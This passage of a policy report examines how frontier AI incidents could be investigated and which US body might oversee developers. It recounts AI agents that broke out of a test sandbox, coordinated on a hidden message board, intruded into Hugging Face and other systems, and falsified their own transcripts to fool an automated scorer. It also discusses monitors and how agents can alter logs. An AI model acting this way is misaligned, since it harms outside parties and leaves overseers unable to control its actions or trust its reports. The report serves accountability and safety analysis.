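The federal practices include preserving model weights and test environments as far as an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to examine how its guidance on logs should cover AI. Missing logs can hinder an investigation. For example, Microsoft could not establish how the hackers got its key, partly because it no longer had the relevant logs. The victim's records deserve equal attention because an agent can alter logs inside its own environment but usually can't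 alter those of a system it has only sent a message to. A victim that deletes logs after 60 days loses this evidence if it hears of the incident after 84.

Preserving the model itself is cheap. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes, which would cost about $80 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Security is the bigger concern, since each extra copy could be stolen. The company could keep the copy on its own premises and give the board a digital fingerprint of it, so that investigators can detect any change.

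Investigators would also need computing power to run the accident again, which crash investigators cannot do. For the visa case, they could restore the model, the prompt and the broken practice form in a sealed environment and run the task 100 times. Suppose the model looked for the real form in 30 of those runs, in none of 100 runs with a working practice form, and in 2 of 100 runs with the broken form and a clear instruction to stop if the form failed. These results would be good evidence, much more convincing than an engineer's opinion, that the broken form triggered the behaviour and that vague instructions allowed it.

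Some events would be hard to reproduce this way. As in red teaming, a rare failure might take thousands of runs to appear again. The websites involved may have changed, and other agents may have influenced the original agent. A model might also recognise the reconstruction as a test. A failure to reproduce the event is therefore weak evidence that the company's account was wrong, and investigators would have to rely more on the logs.

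Because most of this evidence belongs to the company, an AI board would need subpoena power and a legal order requiring the company to preserve evidence as soon as an incident is reported. The board could examine weights and designs on the company's premises and publish a version of its report without the most sensitive details. Interviews might be the hardest part, because engineers would need to speak without a manager in the room and the law would have to protect them from dismissal for doing so.

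### Who might investigate

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, proposed a "National Algorithms Safety Board" in 2017. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) treats frontier AI as a "security-critical" sector, like aviation and civilian nuclear power, and calls for a compulsory incident regime. That regime would cover models only after deployment, but many of the 2026 incidents happened during training or testing.

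The FRONTIER Act would not create an investigating body. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' incident reports and could order an extra assessment from a licensed IVO. But that IVO might have approved the developer's protections a few months earlier, and the Under Secretary would have licensed the IVO. Both would have a reason to find that nobody could have foreseen the incident.

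In November, a bipartisan group of House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. It already has more than two dozen members. According to Lau and colleagues, the caucus plans to respond rapidly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. Members would use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to assess the causes and inform Congress's response.

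This could help Congress in the first days after an incident, when members must decide whether to hold hearings or change a bill. But it is a weak substitute for an investigation, because a caucus is an informal group that cannot issue subpoenas, and one that relies on industry contacts will hear mainly what those contacts want to tell it. House committees do have subpoena power, and Democrats have signalled that once they take control in January, they will examine how AI companies disclose incidents. Committee hearings can compel the release of documents, but they are partisan and public, which makes engineers less likely to admit uncertainty.

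For now, outside investigators need the developer's consent, as they did in the inquiries into July's Hugging Face breach. The developer can set the scope and decide how long they stay.

### Would a permanent board be worth having?

The best reason for a board is that several companies can have the same weakness without knowing it. Developers use similar training methods and often the same contractors, so a fault in one company's test environment may well exist in another's. A company that reviews its own incident usually fixes only its own system. A board could tell other developers what to check and then confirm whether they had checked it.

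A board would also give the public an account from investigators with no stake in the findings. Developers may describe an incident as a configuration error, while critics see a model out of control. Often both the configuration and the model's behavior contributed, and the remedy depends on how much each did.

The NTSB has shown that this kind of inquiry can work for software. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found from the car's data that it had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but had never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at her phone. The board cited the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight. A purely technical review would have missed most of that. But a frontier model is much harder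 to interpret than the car's software, so investigators may sometimes have to report that they don't know why it acted as it did.

The NTSB's timetable would suit frontier AI poorly, because models change every few months and a board might spend a year explaining the behaviour of one that nobody uses any more. Investigations could still be useful, because access controls, slow detection and ignored alerts change less quickly than models do. Frontier AI lacks aviation's decades of comparable accidents, but a board would have plenty of cases to examine. Between July and October 2026, four developers disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by AI agents during training or testing, about half of which reached an outside party, according to TechRadar. A small board could publish facts within 30 days, issue urgent warnings before it knew the cause, and save full investigations for a handful of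 cases a year.

Leaks are a more serious objection. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help a criminal repeat it, and a board that held several developers' secrets would attract spies. Leaving the weights and most logs with the company would reduce the damage from a break-in. The board would still have to withhold some of what it learned, and the public would have to trust its judgement. The public would have more reason to trust a body with no financial stake in the developer.

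*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends a cheaper alternative, a system for reporting harmful events. According to the report, existing regulators could often use their current powers to deal with the risks this system uncovered. This seems right for ordinary harms, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but no existing regulator has much experience of models that evade their developer's controls.

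### Honest reports and the fear of lawsuits

A useful incident report states what failed, when the company knew and which safeguards were missing. As Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. A company's lawyers will therefore advise it to write as little as possible, and engineers who fear for their jobs will also write as little as they can.

Safety boards separate the inquiry from blame. The NTSB's investigators look for causes, and courts decide separately who must pay. Since 1976, aviation has gone further for near misses by letting pilots and controllers report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If they report within ten days, the FAA generally will not penalise them for an unintentional violation, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose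 AI* examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers whether a regulator or a body without regulatory powers should receive the reports. The NASA example supports sending near-miss reports to a body that can't punish anyone.

The FRONTIER Act does little to resolve this tension. It would let developers report confidentially and limit the number of officials who read the reports, but its reporting section does not bar anyone from using a report in court. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports and could also sue the company for penalties. Congress passed a better rule for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in a 2022 law, which prevents plaintiffs from using a company's incident report to CISA as evidence but still lets them seek the underlying records.

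A similar rule for AI would protect the report, statements to investigators and the board's conclusions, but not the original logs. Victims would reasonably object that the board's analysis might be their best evidence, since few of them could afford to repeat it. Publishing the factual record, as the NTSB does, would help them. A company that destroyed evidence or lied should lose the protection, because otherwise it could misbehave and still be protected.

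Legal protection for incident reports works best when combined with penalties for failing to report. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an honest report would expose a company to $50 million in expected legal costs. If the company stays silent for 84 days after the deadline, the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $1 million a day comes to $84 million. With a 30% chance of being discovered and facing both the fine and the same $50 million in legal costs, the expected cost of silence is about $40 million, which is less than the cost of reporting. If a rule on evidence cut the cost of an honest report to $20 million, reporting would become cheaper without any increase in the fine.

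## The investigations of the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no accident board existed to find out why. OpenAI investigated itself and invited three outsiders to study the agents' behavior. The outsiders had no legal powers, so the case shows roughly what an investigation can achieve when it depends on the company's consent.

### From the first warnings to the reports

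The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must use a particular software flaw to break into a program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline, but the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
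| 27 June | A security alert leads to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken control of an internal service |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume after repairs |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents, and says so publicly the next day |
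| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an alert about odd activity in OpenAI's network led its staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion, so the companies realised they might be investigating the same event. The agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

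Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The message board is the clearest example. One team had seen it in late May, and the staff who handled the June alert also knew about it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know it existed or understand why it mattered.

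### How the outside inquiry worked

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried out the inquiry. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they took no fee, but that OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models, which they used to analyse the evidence.

On 29 July they agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

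METR had proposed a much broader investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to trace bad behaviour back to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

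OpenAI planned a two-day visit but eventually allowed six days over three visits, and the extra days changed the result. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts (records of what one agent did and reasoned) and received about 200 more during the first visit. On 3 August they asked for either a broader set or permission to publish with a clear warning about the gaps. OpenAI chose the warning, saying that collecting the data would take too long.

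During the second visit, the investigators tested how much activity was missing from their transcripts. They took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated that the investigators' transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, bringing their total to about 1,300. The investigators took a new sample of 100 messages and matched 99 to an agent in the enlarged set.

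A company acting in good faith can still choose a misleading sample. OpenAI had picked the first transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which is a sensible way to find the worst behaviour but doesn't reliably show how common it was. The investigators discovered the problem only because they could compare the transcripts with the full message board.

They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question or rerun the main model, an internal research model that OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

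### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of the agents joined the attack. The internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

The investigators found that agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags within hours of setting up the board. They kept going because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer and hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how it worked. Early accounts gave a simpler motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

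Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When asked to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The exact split deserves little weight because the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully and the two motives overlap.

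The agents had misunderstood the test. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how the agents got the flag, and they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but this rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues report that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase quickly joined in. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

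Agents had also learned to falsify parts of their own records, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear cases. The falsifications that investigators found were small, obvious tests aimed at the automated scorer, but the investigators could not rule out better forgeries, which would be designed to avoid detection.

### Where OpenAI's account agrees and what it adds

The two reports agree that the internal model mostly drove the attack, and that unsolvable tasks and agents adopting one another's goals made it worse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

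The accounts differ slightly on the motive. OpenAI names looking up solutions online as a primary driver, although it also says that many agents continued the attack because of what they believed about the scorer. The difference affects the remedy, because keeping answers off the internet might stop an agent that wants to copy them but would not stop one that already has the answer and wants to disguise how it got it.

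OpenAI's account covers much that the outsiders could not examine. It describes the missed warnings and a further intrusion into OpenAI's own network, which continued until 19 July. OpenAI also found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the system became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training had rewarded this behaviour. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

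That conclusion is plausible, and it is more believable because it is unflattering to OpenAI. But Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. The security firm CrowdStrike, working for OpenAI's lawyers, did help validate key findings.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and delayed its largest planned run, which it later said it had restarted on 28 August. It also tightened the separation between test systems and the internet and began training models to stop safely when a task is broken.

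It also extended its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had not covered the evaluations in July. The monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have stopped the June run if a monitor had given its alert the top rating.

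OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. No outsider has confirmed this. OpenAI also improved these monitors with the July incident in mind, so their performance on that incident is weak evidence of how they would handle a new one.

### The Australian Medicare case

Another incident, in June 2026, involved access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Parliament examined the case in October.

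Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it, so OpenAI had to explain a breach that was already public. In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the government at least ten days, and perhaps as long as 40, after learning of the access. If the FRONTIER Act had been law and had covered the incident, its 72-hour limit would have expired by 3 September. But the bill requires reports to go to an American official, so a foreign victim would need a separate right to be told about the breach.

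The METR and Redwood inquiry could not have uncovered the case. It covered events from 26 June, about eight days after the access, and its terms excluded attacks on other targets and the question of whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Parliament could at least ask about these in public, though a national parliament will struggle to compel answers from a company whose records and engineers are in another country.

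### METR's inquiry into Anthropic

In a review of 141,006 evaluation runs, Anthropic found the three break-ins by Claude that it disclosed in July. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later, much larger search brought the total to four. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner.

The terms Anthropic describes for METR's investigation are better than OpenAI's were. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The work was still under way in early October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

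METR has a dispute about causes to examine. The Next Web treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, because the test environments wrongly led the models to believe that they were in a simulation. Anthropic also blames the models in its own review, which found that Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. Both explanations could be right, but the first would mainly require better contractors and the second would require changes to Claude. Irregular, the partner in the first three incidents, presumably holds some of the evidence, and an agreement with Anthropic does not oblige Irregular to hand over its records.

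### The federal probes

The FTC and the Senate have powers that METR lacks. The FTC, for example, can demand documents and testimony. But Axios reported that its investigation of AI companies began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the breach was not the original reason for it. Under the law on deceptive conduct, the FTC could investigate whether OpenAI misled customers about its security, a narrower question than why 700 agents attacked another company. FTC investigations are normally confidential, so other developers may learn nothing from this one unless it ends in a lawsuit or settlement.

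In September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. A Senate committee can question executives under oath and ask why staff let the June evaluation continue. But as of December, Hawley's party is about to lose its majority, and a minority senator generally cannot issue subpoenas without support from the majority. The inquiry's future therefore depends partly on whether Democrats want to continue it.

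### What legal powers would have changed

The METR inquiry does fairly well on independence, the first of the five questions to ask of any checker. OpenAI paid no fee and did not write the conclusions, but it chose whom to invite. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their findings. Investigators with a legal right of entry would not have this worry, but they would still depend on OpenAI's engineers to explain its systems, much as an accident board depends on the manufacturer's specialists.

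Legal powers would have done the most to expand what the investigators could see and compel. With a subpoena, they could have insisted on the broader transcripts on 3 August. They could also have examined the decisions that OpenAI excluded: why on-call staff let the June run continue, why the May observations did not reach the people in charge, and who approved the restart on 7 July. So far only OpenAI has answered these questions, and it says it is still reviewing them. Staff might also speak more freely with legal protection, especially since OpenAI later dismissed the researcher who had been METR's main technical contact.

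A subpoena cannot recover evidence that no longer exists. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The rest was missing partly because resets of the agents' computers had erased it. Agents also gained access to more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July and might have altered records there. An order to preserve evidence after the 20 July discovery would have come too late to prevent the erasure or any alteration.

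Legal powers would not have enabled three people to read everything either. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million each, the 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time at 250 words a minute. The investigators delegated most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, overlooked data and sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. A public board would face the same problem unless it had more time, more staff and a model from another developer, ideally run on computers that the company under investigation did not control.

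The public learned a great deal quickly. The investigators' report runs to 91 pages and OpenAI's to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators published theirs 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers, while an accident board usually needs about a month to publish just the preliminary facts. OpenAI's cooperation probably helped, since a company fighting a subpoena might have taken longer to produce the same transcripts.

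OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they flagged. An official with a legal right to read both versions could have checked that statement, though some passages would still have had to stay secret.

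## An interagency commission or a dedicated agency

An official who checks a company's redactions has to work for some agency, and no federal body is yet responsible for overseeing frontier developers, although several agencies do parts of the job. Proposals for a public overseer differ on how much power it needs and whether Congress should build it from existing agencies or create a new one.

### What a public overseer could do

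The proposals give an overseer some or all of six functions.

| Function | What it involves | Who does it in the US now |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Saying what developers must test for and how good their safeguards must be | NIST and CAISI, through voluntary guidance |
| Licensing assessors | Deciding which private firms may check developers, and removing bad ones | No federal body |
| Receiving reports | Collecting incident reports and looking for patterns across companies | State offices; federal agencies if the developer volunteers |
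| Ordering corrections | Making a company repair a named weakness by a set date | Nobody, unless the company has broken some other law |
| Stopping a model | Blocking or suspending its release or use | Commerce Department, through export controls |
| Coordinating agencies | Sharing findings and settling who acts | Super Intelligence Force, until February 2027 |

These functions need different kinds of organisation. Coordination requires senior people who can commit their departments. Setting good standards requires specialists who stay for years, and ordering a model to be stopped requires someone who can decide within days and justify the decision to a judge. A body that coordinates well may therefore be bad at issuing orders.

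### Four forms compared

An interagency commission brings together the heads or delegates of existing agencies. The alternatives are an office inside one department, a separate agency with its own commissioners, and an industry-funded body supervised by a government regulator.

| Form | Powers | Expertise | Speed | Funding | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency commission | Often only those its members already have | Broad, but on loan | Quick to set up, slow to agree | Members' budgets | Low, since most members serve the president |
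| Office in a department | Whatever Congress grants | Its own staff plus the department's | Quick, since one official decides | Yearly budget, perhaps fees | Low, since it answers to a cabinet member |
| Independent agency | Can cover all six functions | Deepest once it has hired | Slow to set up, and often slow to decide | Yearly budget or fees | High until June 2026, now much lower |
| Industry-funded body | Can set rules and fine members, but needs government backing to stop a model | Can pay industry salaries | Can start with volunteers | Fees from developers | Fairly high from the president, weak from the industry |

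### Two committees and their records

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which the Treasury secretary chairs. Most of its ten voting members are heads of financial regulators. Before the crisis, each regulator watched its own banks, insurers or markets, and nobody was responsible for dangers that spread between them. Frontier AI poses the same problem, because one model may worry health officials, energy officials and the intelligence agencies for different reasons.

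FSOC's strongest power is to place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if two-thirds of its members, including the chair, vote that the company's collapse could endanger the financial system. It did this to four companies in 2013 and 2014, but by late 2018 none was still supervised this way. GE Capital had sold so much of its business that it no longer posed the danger, which was a success. MetLife persuaded a federal judge in 2016 that the council had ignored the cost of its decision and departed from its own guidance, and the Trump administration dropped the appeal. The council itself released AIG and Prudential after the change of administration. A committee of political appointees can therefore abandon a power that Congress has not repealed.

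FSOC did better when it put pressure on one of its own members. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not find a majority for stricter rules on money market funds, which had suffered a run in 2008. FSOC published recommendations that autumn, and the SEC adopted new rules in 2014.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) has more day-to-day power. The Treasury again leads it, and nine agencies and White House offices vote. It handled more than 300 filings in 2023. It works to legal deadlines, negotiates conditions with companies and can fine those that break them. In 2024 it announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and failing to report it promptly. An interagency body can evidently enforce its decisions if Congress gives it deadlines and the power to impose penalties.

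The committee has more trouble with cases that divide its members, because it works by consensus. If each of nine members independently had, say, a 95% chance of supporting a decision, all nine would agree only 63% of the time. Real members talk to each other and agree more often, but the hardest cases go to the president. In December 2024 the committee could not agree on whether to let Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. President Biden, who had publicly opposed the sale months before the review ended, blocked it in January 2025. President Trump approved it in June, after Nippon Steel gave the government a "golden share" with a veto over some company decisions. The security risk had hardly changed in those five months, so the evidence alone does not easily explain the reversal.

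### The Super Intelligence Force

The nearest thing to an interagency commission for AI is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the members, and venture capitalist David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. According to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), the Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who is reportedly also a member and so would receive findings she helped write.

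*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the members adopted a charter at their first meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period. The Force's report is therefore due on about 12 February 2027, or 1 February if the period is counted from Trump's announcement. It is supposed to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

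Three committees handle most of the task force's work, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael leads the one on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a separate group on the White House Accord. The task force also asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", and Sacks will lead that study.

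The Force has the membership of an interagency commission but few oversight powers. It cannot license an assessor, order a fix or stop a model. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Force's leaders have told developers to report incidents promptly, but *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The charter treats the industry as the main manager of risk and looks for improvements under existing legal powers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

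The Force did get the Accord's six signatories to accept dates in December for promises that had none. Under its reported charter, it would also examine whether the law should require developers to report breaches and jailbreaks, so it may recommend a duty that it cannot impose. Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, objects that the Force lacks a durable strategy backed by authority from Congress. She has a good point, since a president can end a task force as easily as he created it, and the administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2025. The charter allows the White House to extend the work or hand it to an agency after the 120 days, but does not require either.

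### An office in the Commerce Department

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616) has the most detailed design for an oversight office within an existing department. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced it in December 2024 with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent, and it lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended. Earlier that year, Romney and three of the cosponsors had listed several possible overseers, including an interagency body, the Energy Department and a new agency. They settled on an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

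The bill kept part of the interagency idea. Eight agencies, including the National Security Agency and the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. A Senate-confirmed Under Secretary with national security experience would run the office and could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules.

The office would design a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The test would measure how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The developer would run the test and submit the results. The Under Secretary could ask for more material and forbid the release of a model with inadequate safeguards.

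Two of the bill's definitions leave out much of what went wrong in 2026. The bill covers a model only when the developer gives someone outside the company access, so it would not have required a review of the internal research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The required test is also limited to five listed risk areas, so it would cover a model's tendency to deceive its developer only if that tendency created one of the listed dangers.

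The FRONTIER Act covers internal use and would give its Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security most of the six functions, leaving the power to stop a model with the Secretary of Commerce. But the July text creates this post in a single line of its definitions. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, and the bill provides no budget for the office and no special power to hire experts. The same sponsors' more practical June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and let it pay specialists above the normal government scale. Trahan's rewrite of the bill could restore these provisions.

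The Commerce Department is an obvious place for an oversight body because it already has CAISI, NIST and the bureau that enforces export controls. But it also promotes American business, so an official who reports to the Secretary of Commerce may find it awkward to block a valuable export.

### Nuclear regulation and the independent agency

Congress faced a similar conflict with nuclear power. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and regulated their safety, and critics thought it usually put promotion ahead of safety. Congress split the agency and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has five commissioners with staggered terms, no more than three of them from one party. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called for a similar independent body to license the developers of advanced AI models.

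The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can license a plant, order repairs and shut a reactor down. It permanently stations its own inspectors at every operating plant, whereas evaluators embedded at AI companies are there only by agreement. No US commercial reactor has had a partial meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979, though this is partly because of better training and industry self-inspection after that accident.

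The NRC has also been too accommodating. In 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year because of suspected cracks. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through the reactor's steel lid, leaving less than half an inch of inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's finances had strongly influenced the delay. The NRC was a separate agency with full legal powers, but its reluctance to use them nearly led to a serious accident.

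Critics of nuclear regulation complain more about delay. The NRC accepted NuScale's application for a small reactor design in March 2017 and certified the design in January 2023. A reactor may run for 60 years, so a review of nearly six years is expensive but bearable. Several generations of frontier models would become obsolete in that time, so an AI agency could not copy the NRC's review process even if it copied its powers.

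#### What the Supreme Court changed

The case for an independent agency used to rest largely on its commissioners' job security. Congress could bar the president from removing a commissioner without a good reason, such as neglect of duty, and the Supreme Court upheld this protection for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In March 2025, Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, telling them only that their continued service did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, the Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he was entitled to dismiss them and overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains.

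Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, because otherwise voters cannot hold the president responsible for what they do. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, called the ruling "grievously wrong", according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Both arguments apply to AI. Voters should be able to hold someone responsible for a bad decision about a dangerous model, but the technical judgement in such decisions should not depend on who won the election.

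The old rule now applies only to an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", according to the ruling as quoted in National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). A body that licenses assessors, fines developers or stops models almost certainly exercises that power. One that only studied models and published advice might still qualify for protection. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was exceptionally broad. In a separate 5-4 decision, the Court let Lisa Cook stay on the Federal Reserve's board while her case continues, but an AI agency would have difficulty claiming a central bank's special status.

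Trump had dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, before the ruling. Congress can still make political control harder and more visible by requiring Senate confirmation, funding the agency through fees so that a president cannot weaken it by cutting its budget, and making it publish its reasons. None of these measures protects a commissioner who refuses an order from the White House. The advantage of a separate agency over an office in Commerce is therefore much smaller than it was a year ago. Its main remaining advantage is that it would have no duty to promote the industry.

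### A body that the industry pays for

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July 2026. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, is funded by their fees and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release for tests of its cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing models in the United States. Three days after the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

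FINRA can discipline its members, hire without following civil service rules, and write rules subject to SEC approval. But it failed badly in the case of Allen Stanford, whose fraud went on for years and reached about $7 billion. A review that FINRA commissioned found in 2009 that its staff had received credible warnings from at least five sources that Stanford was selling fraudulent certificates of deposit. Staff had doubted that they had authority over the certificates. An AI body that could test only finished models might similarly hesitate to act on a warning about training.

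Courts also limit what a private regulator can do alone. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution probably does not let a private body use such a power without government supervision. A standards body would probably need a government agency to confirm any order blocking a model before it took effect. Hassabis's plan would therefore still need a public overseer with its own technical staff.

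Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom advised the National Security Agency and NIST on AI, support the general idea but see the same conflict of interest that damaged the credit-rating agencies. FINRA addresses this conflict with a board on which public members outnumber industry members, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members can acquire conflicts of their own. They propose that non-industry funds pay for writing the standards, developers pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public service do the evaluations. Developers would also sign multiyear agreements tying their funding to access, including access to unreleased models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

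The split is sensible, but a developer that disliked the results could decline to renew a multiyear contract, so a legal duty would last longer. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that FINRA has never had to handle findings that were national security secrets. An AI body's early access to every leading model would make it a target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding before the first test which results will be public, which only the developer will see and which the government will classify, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has set limits.

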